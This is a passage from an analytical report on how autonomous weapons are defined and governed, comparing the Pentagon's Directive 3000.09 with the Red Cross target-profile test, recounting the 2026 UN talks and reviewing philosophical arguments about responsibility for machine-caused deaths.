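The directive constrains autonomous weapons mainly through two senior reviews. Before a weapon enters formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it reaches troops, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Research and early prototyping come before the first review, so a laboratory can build and test an autonomous weapon without these approvals.

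The 2012 version gave reviewers five points to check in the first round and six in the second. The 2023 version gives them seven in each. They check that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement, that it can finish an engagement within the intended time and area or else stop and request operator input, that testing has been realistic, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. One addition, which applies directly to the delivery lorry, requires reviewers to verify that the weapon's design and planned use, including its target-selection logic, account for "risks to non-targets".

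Allen had worried that each retraining of a weapon's software might trigger the whole review process again. The 2023 text requires a new review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. That is workable, but someone must still judge when retraining has changed the software enough to need a new review.

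Several kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews, though they still need testing and ordinary approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against materiel
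- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of jamming

Horowitz writes that the Phalanx gun is exempt from senior review because it is used for defence, and Patriot would probably be exempt too. The exemption makes sense because these weapons are old, people supervise them and a slow response can be fatal. But it doesn't show that a weapon is safe, since Patriot's automatic mode contributed to the death of Lieutenant White in 2003.

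The directive does not cover some systems at all, including cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions and weapons that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided bombs. A mine nearly meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, since someone arms it and it later detonates against whatever triggers its fuse. Mines have their own treaties, so excluding them leaves a smaller gap than it seems to. Excluding cyber capabilities may leave a larger one, because the selection test would not apply to a program that picks computer systems and disables them, even though it could cause serious physical harm.

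The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version did not let a waiver cover the legal review, but the 2023 version omits that exception. A separate paragraph still requires the armed services to have lawyers review every weapon, so a waiver seems to remove only the senior officials' check that the legal review took place. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers.

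Outsiders can't tell how well the reviews work. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the Pentagon had tried to get a weapon through them, and he took this as proof of how demanding the reviews were. It could equally reflect the belief, which Horowitz says was common inside the Pentagon, that the policy banned autonomous weapons. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

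### The case for the test

Horowitz defends the directive partly by pointing to weapons that already exist. He imagines a future air-to-air missile for use where radio links fail. A commander authorises force and a pilot fires the missile, which nobody can call back after launch. It switches on its seeker, uses image-recognition software to find an aircraft and destroys it. Horowitz argues that the commander and pilot make the same decisions when the pilot fires today's radar-guided AIM-120, and that the only difference is a smarter seeker.

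The comparison holds if the pilot has chosen a particular aircraft before firing. If the pilot has chosen only an area of sky, the new missile selects the target, which the pilot normally does with an AIM-120. The selection test distinguishes between these cases, which is a point in the directive's favour, though slightly different from the one Horowitz was making.

The test also excludes many autonomous functions that don't need special treatment. Allen's example is a hypersonic missile that adjusts its own flight path. This takes sophisticated software, but a person still chooses where the missile goes. The test also doesn't depend on whether a weapon uses machine learning. The Harpy counts as autonomous because it can select a radar itself, which it can do without modern AI by comparing signals with a stored library.

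The directive doesn't prohibit any type of weapon, so reviewers can judge each one by its technology and mission. Horowitz argues that autonomy is generally easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. Enemy ships and aircraft, for example, are comparatively easy to recognise. He expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight and a narrower mission, because it would meet so many different situations on the ground. A single rule for all these weapons might be too strict for those used against ships and aircraft or too loose for tanks.

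Horowitz adds that any decent weapon should meet these requirements, and that nobody has a stronger interest in reliable weapons than the troops who use them. This argument is convincing for failures that endanger the troops or the mission, but weaker when a weapon wrongly selects a lorry beside a road, because the attacker may lose only a munition.

### A formation that scatters

In an example from Just Security, a commander selects a particular tank formation as the target for a drone swarm, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, at least twenty minutes after the sighting. The weapons look semi-autonomous at launch because the commander selected the formation. The example tests the idea of a specific target group by raising the question of whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one at a time.

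Whether a drone is still attacking the group the commander selected after the tanks scatter depends on what made them a group. If the group is a set of individual vehicles, it still exists, and a drone that can tell those tanks from all others is still attacking it. If the group is an arrangement, such as a column on a road, it no longer exists. Most drones could probably recognise only the model, so they would be searching for a type of tank, which the directive expressly excludes from what counts as a specific target group.

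A hypothetical example shows how quickly the original choice loses influence over which tanks the swarm finds. Suppose the formation had ten tanks, each can drive at 30 km/h in any direction, and other tanks of the same model are spread across the area at a density of one per 20 square kilometres. If the swarm is equally likely to find any tank within reach, the chance that a tank it finds came from the formation is 10 ÷ (10 + the number of other tanks within reach).

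| Time since anyone saw the formation | Area where its tanks might be | Other tanks in that area | Chance that a tank is from the formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 km² | 1 | 91% |
| 10 minutes | 79 km² | 4 | 72% |
| 20 minutes | 314 km² | 16 | 39% |

After 20 minutes, no human has selected most of the tanks the swarm might hit. If they are all enemy tanks, the attack may still be lawful, but the swarm has selected the targets. If some are friendly, the brigade may be about to cause an unintended engagement.

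The directive doesn't give a percentage at which a weapon stops being semi-autonomous. For missiles that lock on after launch, it requires only procedures that "maximize the probability" of finding only the selected targets, and 39% might be the best anyone could manage. A more useful clause says that if a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended, it must stop or get more input from the operator. A brigade that meant to attack a column on a road should therefore have its drones turn back or request input if they can't do so within those limits. But a brigade could also declare in advance that it intends to attack every tank of that model within ten kilometres. The drones could then carry on without breaching the limits, though the weapon would be autonomous and need the senior reviews.

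Just Security also points out that it is unclear how command responsibility would apply if the swarm then broke the laws of war. An order specifying what should happen if the formation broke up would at least show what the commander had accepted. Keeping a reconnaissance drone over the tanks would be better, because someone could then select them again.

### A category that depends on intention

The two main definitions use different criteria. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that people intend to use only on targets they have selected. A drone that can select and engage targets by itself fits both definitions if its users intend to select every target.

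A weapon does not need the senior reviews if it has no mode in which anyone intends it to act autonomously. Anduril's Altius, whose operator reportedly makes the final decision on each attack, could therefore count as semi-autonomous even if its software could select and engage targets without the operator. If that procedure changed, the same drone would be classed as autonomous.

Outside observers can find it very hard to establish which class applied. A 2021 UN report described the possible autonomous use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating forces and supply convoys in Libya. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drone was fully autonomous and says that a human operator carries out its strike missions. Examining a recovered Kargu-2 might show what its software can do, but not necessarily what its users intended that day.

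There are good reasons not to base the test on a weapon's capability alone. Any missile with a capable seeker might select a target in some circumstances, so such a test could send much of the existing arsenal to senior review. It would also discourage manufacturers from fitting the recognition software that keeps a seeker from homing in on passing traffic.

The directive has two checks on false or changing intentions. Officials should record why a weapon doesn't need senior review, once before development and again before fielding, and commanders may not later use or modify it in a way that would require that review. Both checks depend on records the public never sees. A locked mode that takes a deliberate, logged act to change would be better evidence of intention than a line in a manual. If a crew under jamming can switch from one mode to the other by changing a menu setting, the reviewers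 should probably treat the weapon as autonomous from the start.

### Software that assigns the targets

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS think the Pentagon is wrong to focus on the drone or missile. They argue that people tend to apply the directive there, while the choice of target is moving into command software. That software can already combine sensor feeds and assign tasks to large numbers of drones, and they expect it will soon select targets and direct strikes without human involvement. They propose defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, whether it is part of a munition or the software that commands one.

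A program could find twenty vehicles, decide to strike them and send one set of coordinates to each of twenty drones. Each drone would strike only the coordinates it was given. The drones' maker could truthfully say that they never choose a target, and the program's maker could say that the program carries no explosives.

The current text arguably covers this arrangement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages targets that an operator has selected, and an operator is a person. No person selected the twenty vehicles, so the program and the drones together form an autonomous weapon. It is unclear whether anyone has to submit the combination for review. The 2023 version added an exclusion for systems "that are not weapon systems" but leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms. An office that buys only the software could easily conclude that the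 directive does not apply.

Bondar and Mande are right that this needs fixing, but their proposal has two different scopes. Their definition would cover the program with the twenty drones and exclude a system like Maven as long as a person approves each strike. A sentence later, they extend the directive to any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. The narrower version is much more practical. It would be enough to require that software and a weapon be reviewed together whenever the software passes the weapon a target that no person selected.

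Horowitz has a similar view of the danger. In the interview with Schneider, he worried less about rogue drone swarms than about senior leaders who trust tools like Maven too much. The selection test gives little protection against that, because a leader who accepts every recommendation is still, by definition, the one who selects.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs American security agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires an annual review after that. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum contains no new definition of autonomy or target selection.

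The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Horowitz said that people already expected an update and that everything depended on its contents, which were still unknown. US Senator Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations.

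No updated directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the date or finished a version without releasing it, as it did with its revised targeting doctrine in April. Meanwhile, it is building a command to field drones and robotic weapons in large numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is scheduled to start operating by October 2027, but does not mention a revised directive. Until one is released, nobody outside the government can know whether the selection test has changed.

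Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met". The obligations, listed just before, are not to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and to respect civil liberties and Americans' privacy. The sentence imposing this duty does not mention engagements, and it would not identify who answers for the driver of the lorry. Horowitz reads the memorandum more broadly, as making commanders responsible for the appropriate use of AI in general, and its opening does praise an "unbroken chain of command and accountability".

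## The target-profile test of the Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) classifies a weapon by what triggers the strike, whereas the Pentagon's directive classifies it by who selects the target. The ICRC's October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, explains the test most fully. It was reissued that December with an executive summary.

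The paper defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets "without human intervention". It uses that phrase to mean that, after a person activates the weapon, a match between its sensor readings and a target profile triggers the strike. The sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed, weight or radar signals. A target profile is a general description of a kind of target, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon therefore doesn't know which object it will hit, or exactly when or where.

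In variant D, the stored description of the radar truck is the target profile. The lorry's measurements came close enough to match, and the munition attacked it.

### From critical functions to target profiles

The ICRC reached this definition in steps. In 2016 it published a report on an expert meeting about autonomy in the "critical functions" of weapons, meaning selecting and attacking targets. This focus kept autopilots and similar aids out of the debate, but it described only what the machine did.

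In May 2021 the ICRC's president asked states for binding rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. The position the ICRC published that year added the target profile and the point that the user does not know the target, time or place. The 2025 paper keeps both and builds a detailed legal argument on them. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a short paper for diplomats, makes the second point more simply, saying that users probably won't know "who or what will be struck, or when and where".

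The target profile helps describe weapons such as landmines, for which "selecting" is an odd word. A mine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, so its target profile is a weight. Whoever buried it knows exactly where it will explode, but not when or who the victim will be. A weapon can therefore meet the ICRC's definition even if its user knows one of the three elements (target, time and place).

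### Where the two tests differ

Besides mines, the ICRC counts several weapons already in service as autonomous, at least in some modes, though none of them needs AI. They include certain loitering munitions, ships' close-in guns, sensor-fused munitions (which fire when their sensors detect a suitable vehicle) and active protection systems (which shoot down rockets approaching a tank).

Autonomy in other functions, such as navigation or locking on to a pre-defined target, does not make a weapon autonomous under this test. The test also excludes decision-support systems, which the ICRC addresses in a separate submission to the UN Secretary-General.

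| Weapon or case | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC test | What decides the ICRC's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile, locked on before launch | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | A person defined the target and the missile follows it |
| Landmine | Not covered | Autonomous | Whatever comes along sets it off |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Autonomous but supervised, normally exempt from senior review | Autonomous | An incoming object that fits the profile triggers the gun |
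| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | A person chooses a type of radar and an area, not a particular radar |
| Software proposals that a person approves | The weapon is semi-autonomous | Outside the test | The software supports a human decision |
| Variant A | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous, unless its designers let the seeker look for a substitute | The officer chose the radar before launch |
| Variant B | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | The officer approved a strike on that vehicle |
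| Variant C | Semi-autonomous, if the three vehicles are a specific target group | Probably autonomous | The officer knew the group but not which vehicle the munition would hit |
| Variant D | Autonomous | Autonomous | A match with the stored description triggers the strike |

The tests differ on mines and on variant C. The Pentagon leaves mines to other rules, so the difference over mines is partly about which rules cover them. On variant C, the tests disagree about where autonomy begins. For the Pentagon, naming the group counts as selecting the target. The ICRC's definition depends on whether the user chose the specific object, and its inclusion of sensor-fused munitions suggests that choosing a group is not enough. The CBU-105 is one such munition, and each of its submunitions picks out an armoured vehicle.

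The ICRC's answer on variant C could change if the munition could distinguish the three named vehicles from all others. It would then come closer to locking on to a pre-defined target, although the officer still wouldn't know which of the three it would hit. But the munition attacked a delivery lorry, so its target profile was broader than the group the officer had in mind.

Neither test depends on how carefully the officer in variant B checked the proposal. The strike on the school at Minab would fall outside the ICRC's definition, no matter how much staff relied on Maven, because people sent missiles to coordinates they had approved. The ordinary duty to verify a target still applied.

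### The legal argument

The ICRC does not argue that all autonomous weapons are illegal. It argues that the laws of war already place heavy demands on anyone who uses one:

1. People must judge whether each attack is lawful, and cannot leave that judgement to a machine.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon cannot judge the particular strike, because the user does not know its target, time or place.
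3. The user must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period in which it is active.
4. That is possible only if strict limits keep the range of possible strikes small.

The duty to judge falls on people because states and armed groups can act only through them. Some rules name these people directly, such as the rule that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must take precautions. A machine may do technical work such as measuring and sorting, but a person has to decide whether that work is good enough for the attack to be lawful. Few governments dispute this in principle, and the UN expert group has called human judgement essential. Governments disagree about how closely the judgement must be tied to a particular target.

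The user's ignorance about the strike follows almost directly from the definition, but its extent varies. The user knows more when the weapon is active for a shorter time in a smaller, emptier area.

Whether the user must judge every strike in advance depends on when an attack begins, and the ICRC admits that lawyers disagree about this. In its view, each strike on a particular target is a separate attack that begins when the user activates the weapon. A munition that destroys five radars has therefore carried out five attacks, all starting at the same moment, and each must be lawful. The ICRC reasons that the law requires a human assessment, and that after activation the weapon can strike without a further human decision. It also cites a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules for attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

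If an attack began only when the sensors found a match, the rules would first apply when there might be no person in a position to follow them. The ICRC's earlier starting point is better than that, even though it may look chosen to suit the conclusion. It does mean that an attack can last a very long time, since a mine laid this spring may kill someone years from now, and the duty to call off an unlawful attack would last just as long.

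The need for strict limits depends partly on the target. The law treats tanks, warships and military radars as military objectives by nature, and their status rarely changes between activation and strike. Other objects, such as a hotel temporarily housing troops, become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned is a lawful target only while it serves the army, but a target profile based on the vehicle's shape would still match it afterward.

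People are harder still, because a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Even people disagree about what some signals mean, and a white flag is surrender to some states and a request to talk to others. Sensors also don't measure motive, which can determine whether a civilian is protected from attack. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses that protection if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but not if it is for personal profit.

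The ICRC is equally strict about weapons with software that users cannot understand or predict, particularly if it keeps learning after activation. A commander who cannot anticipate what such a weapon will attack cannot direct it at a military objective. The ICRC compares using one to "blind firing".

### How small is small enough?

A made-up calculation gives some idea of how tight the limits might have to be. Suppose a commander will accept a 1% chance that the weapon attacks a civilian vehicle. If it wrongly matches a share q of such vehicles, and the errors are independent, the number of vehicles that can come within its reach is:

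n = ln(0.99) ÷ ln(1 − q)

On a road with an average of 60 civilian vehicles an hour, the limits would be:

| Share of civilian vehicles wrongly matched | Civilian vehicles before the risk reaches 1% | Time the weapon could watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Less than one | About 30 seconds |
| 0.1% | 10 | About 10 minutes |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 1 hour 40 minutes |

A shorter activation and a better sensor can therefore achieve the same thing. But the commander needs a reliable value for q, which is hard to get in war. Enemies disguise vehicles, jam sensors and feed them false signals, so an error rate measured on a test range may not hold in combat. The ICRC wants to restrict these weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. If the area in fact contains neither, the wrong matches in this example can't occur, whatever the value of q.

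### Objections

Some governments see no need for a treaty. At the UN conference in November 2026, Russia argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, while the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty bans, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The two positions have much the same effect, because voluntary norms would leave existing law as the only binding rules.

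The objection has some force because the ICRC derives most of its limits from existing rules and writes that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already impose many of them. It replies that states read those rules differently and that a treaty would give them a common reading. That is a good case for writing down limits on area and time. Each government also reviews its own weapons, so one state's strict reading does not restrain another.

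The reply works less well for the proposed ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. That may be true, but a significant risk doesn't make every use illegal. Here the ICRC is asking for new law, like the ban on anti-personnel mines.

Another objection is that autonomous weapons might save civilians. The United States argued in Geneva in 2018 that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce accidental harm. People make many mistakes, as the American record of misidentification in Afghanistan shows.

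But accuracy and autonomy are different. A laser-guided bomb is accurate even though a person chooses the target, and recognition software can warn an operator about a bus without being allowed to attack. The ICRC adds that the duty to take precautions may require the attacker to use another weapon if it would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike.

That duty can also favour autonomy. If jamming prevents human control and the only other option is a salvo of unguided rockets, an autonomous weapon that recognises the radar might be the more careful choice. The ICRC's paper gives this possibility little attention. Its proposed limits would still allow such a weapon where no civilians are present, so the dispute is mainly about places where they are. Supporters would need evidence that autonomous weapons cause fewer civilian casualties there. The success rates advertised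 by makers of AI-guided drones measure hits, so they don't provide that evidence.

A critic could also point out that a gunner who shells a wood doesn't know who is under the trees. But the gunner chooses the place and the moment, and an observer can watch the wood until the gun fires. Nothing that enters the wood triggers the shot, whereas an autonomous weapon strikes because something has turned up. This difference shrinks as the weapon is confined to a smaller area and a shorter time. A munition active over a small, empty valley for ten minutes may well be under better control than an artillery barrage, and the ICRC's limits would push autonomous weapons toward that kind of use.

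Finally, the standard may be impossible to meet. The ICRC writes that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, and hardly any weapon could pass that test if it were taken literally. Other passages require only a "reasonable degree of certainty" and cover only changes that a user could reasonably foresee. This milder version is the sensible one, but it doesn't specify how much risk is reasonable. The Pentagon likewise doesn't define the "acceptable levels" it promises.

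### Two bans and a set of limits

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that people design or use to target humans directly. For all others, it proposes that a treaty should:

- allow only targets that are military objectives by nature
- limit how long and over what area the weapon operates
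- limit the number of attacks it can make
- allow its use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- require, as far as feasible, that a person can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, or else that it can destroy or disable itself

Variant D would satisfy some of these limits. A military radar is a target by nature, and the munition was limited in area and time. But ordinary traffic was passing close by, so the person should not have activated it there. A close-in gun on a warship far from civilian shipping could probably meet every limit.

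Most of the limits have precedents. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition detects and engages a single object. The CBU-105 has 40, too many to qualify. In 1997, states banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and the ICRC notes that such bans have not stopped armies from developing related weapons for use against objects.

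The ICRC also argues that bans work best before anyone fields the weapon, as happened with blinding lasers. It believes there is still time to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because armies now use autonomous weapons mainly against objects. That may be too optimistic, given Ukraine's reported test in 2024 of drones that attacked whatever they detected.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) applied these ideas to the draft that states were then negotiating. It urged states to keep the draft's definition of autonomous weapons, its ban on those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, its rules on human judgement and control, and its testing requirements. It also proposed two additions.

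One rule proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prohibit any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. The quoted words resemble the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban depends on what the profile describes, so a weapon that attacks tanks would remain legal even though tanks have crews inside. The ICRC justifies the ban partly by citing dangers outside war, such as police use and the spread of these weapons to criminals and terrorists.

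The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Earlier versions of the draft contained this limit, but the July 2026 version did not. The ICRC illustrates the need for it with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying passengers before the strike.

### What states decided in 2026

The draft came from a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states discuss these weapons. In 2023 states asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work and revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than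 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The agreed text defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control. Campaigners complained that it did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people, and that the United States, Russia and their allies had pushed to weaken it (World Radio Switzerland, *New global accord close to being finalised*). The ICRC had evidently not won the ban it wanted on weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the text good enough to start treaty negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

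The treaty's Seventh Review Conference had to decide on the next step. It ended in Geneva on 21 November after bargaining into the early hours. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. But the 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those that opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

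The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Jurist reports that states will not decide whether it is binding until it has been drafted. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

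The group has made some progress, since its task has changed from formulating elements to drafting an instrument. But the hardest question has been put off until the end of 2028, when any member state can still block a binding text. The ICRC's test has no legal force of its own, although many of the duties behind it already bind armies.

### What the test implies for accountability

The 2025 paper excludes accountability and ethics from its scope. The ICRC still writes that people remain accountable for their judgements about lawfulness, and that the decision to carry out an attack is always a human one.

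Under the ICRC's test, the person who activated the munition in variant D began the attack on the lorry by activating it, even though nobody knew the lorry would be there. Saying that the machine selected the target would be a weak defence. An inquiry would ask whether the person could reasonably have foreseen that a civilian vehicle might match the profile, which is hard to deny on a public road. In a very similar example, the ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it is an indiscriminate attack.

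In variant C the officer would have to explain what had been done to keep other traffic away from the three vehicles. This question is easier to miss under the directive's test, because the choice counts as complete once the officer has named the group.

Under the test, responsibility can also extend to people who never see the battlefield. Users are supposed to understand the sensors, the target profile and the likely errors, but a junior officer knows these things only from engineers, testers and manuals. Suppose the manual gives an error rate of 0.01% and the true rate is 2%. The officer might set limits that looked cautious but still created a serious danger. The blame would then shift towards whoever produced the number or whoever approved the weapon without checking that number.

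There may also be cases in which everyone did what the ICRC asks. For example, the unit might have closed the road, watched it, chosen a ten-minute window and had honestly reported test results, and a lorry driver might still have driven around the barrier and been killed. The commander could be called to explain the decision and might do so well. The ICRC's test would make such deaths rarer, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame for this one.

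## Moral responsibility at each stage

Some philosophers fear that weapons that choose their own targets would often cause deaths for which nobody deserves blame, including killings that would be war crimes if a soldier committed them. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) described the problem for learning machines in general, and *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) made a similar argument about weapons.

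### The argument for a gap

Put together, the two papers give this argument:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Someone who sends out a machine that chooses its own target lacks control and foresight over the particular harm it causes.
3. The people who designed and programmed the machine lack them too.
4. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.
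5. Therefore nobody deserves blame for the harm.

Matthias starts from how people normally assign blame for what machines do. A manufacturer hands control to the user through the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. If someone uses a candle normally and burns down the house, the fault is theirs, but if the candle explodes, the fault is the manufacturer's. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning, because no manual can describe what it will have learned. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from its own camera which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. No operator steered it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the accident came from what the rover learned on Mars.

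Sparrow's example is an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets. Even if they did not, blaming them for the choices of a truly autonomous machine would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander's orders influenced the aircraft but did not determine what it did. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people took seriously. It would then be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier.

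Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines and must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, partly because the victim's family is entitled to know who decided on it and why. He therefore concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons that leave no one responsible for the deaths they cause.

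Sparrow does not extend this conclusion to the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. He compares using one to firing long-range artillery, where the commander accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place and remains responsible if it does. The responsibility gap arises only when a machine has something like beliefs and desires and revises them by itself. The munition in variant D only compares shapes with a stored description, so by Sparrow's reasoning the person who activated it could deserve blame for the lorry driver's death. Matthias's version covers more machines, because it requires only that the machine be unpredictable, but it is most convincing for machines that keep learning in use.

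### What the commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the claim that the commander lacks control. Himmelreich defines a commander as controlling an outcome if it would happen in every relevantly similar situation in which they gave a certain order, and in none in which they didn't. Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a group of surrendering soldiers. The commander did not control that bombing, because in slightly different circumstances the drone would have bombed something else or nothing. But the commander did control whether there was an armed drone in the region that might bomb someone. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome and argues that control over it is enough.

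In one of Himmelreich's examples, a killer uses a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Unlike the killer, the drone's commander meant well, so Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain-rescue leader who orders a risky rescue in which the climber and a ranger both die. The leader has to answer for taking the risk, even if it was reasonable.

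Someone who believes there is a responsibility gap could object that the commander did not foresee that the drone would bomb these soldiers. Himmelreich answers that any commander knows such weapons sometimes hit the wrong target, and that testing should show roughly how often.

This is a good answer for the weapons in the lorry example, because whoever chooses the road and the hour largely determines the risk of a false match, much as a driver affects the risk of a crash by choosing a speed. With the 2% error rate assumed for variant D, the risk of a false match was about 18% with ten vehicles in the area, and it rose steeply with more traffic.

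If a hundred officers each activate such a munition with ten vehicles in the area, and every false match is fatal, about 18 of them will kill somebody. Himmelreich's view has the awkward consequence that all hundred are responsible for the same thing, because they took the same risk, and that the 18 are not strictly responsible for the deaths themselves. Philosophers who believe in moral luck, the idea that results beyond a person's control can affect how much blame they deserve, would reject this, and the families of the dead probably would too.

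Himmelreich also uses "responsible" mainly to mean that the commander must answer for the risk, which is closer to accountability than to blame. He leaves open when the commander is also blameworthy. That presumably depends on what the commander knew, what else they could have done and whether the target was worth the danger.

Matthias argues that even if 97% of a company's lifts perform almost perfectly, the figure doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible for them. That is true when asking who caused a particular failure. But a person can make a bad choice about how often a machine is allowed to fail.

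### Deaths from a fair risk

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) accept that robots could cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, but they deny that this makes it wrong to use the robots.

Simpson and Müller begin with an analogy of Sparrow's. Child soldiers are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but too immature to deserve full blame, and Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons would be in a similar position. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are clearly to blame for killings by the group's child soldiers. Giving a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it is negligent, they argue, and so is deploying a robot that is nearly but not quite competent. This argument covers robots that people know to be unfit, but it is less clear what follows for a robot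 that passed every reasonable test and then did something terrible.

Simpson and Müller find a different kind of gap in ordinary engineering. Every system has what they call a tolerance level, which is how reliable it ought to be, given its cost, its value and who bears the risk. If a bridge falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, but nobody is to blame if a properly built bridge falls in a once-in-300-years flood. With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets its tolerance level. A malaria drug, for example, might be allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. The company may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates, yet not deserve blame.

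For weapons, regulators would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it and commanders would stay within the approved conditions. Anyone who failed to do their part would deserve blame if a civilian died as a result. Some civilians might still die even if everyone did their part, and in that case nobody would be blameworthy.

Simpson and Müller argue that this is acceptable only if the enemy's civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and the risk is as low as the technology allows. To explain why a lower death total is not enough, they use the example of a population of 20 million. Each person starts with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which means 40 expected deaths.

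| Policy | Effect on the risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice of a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

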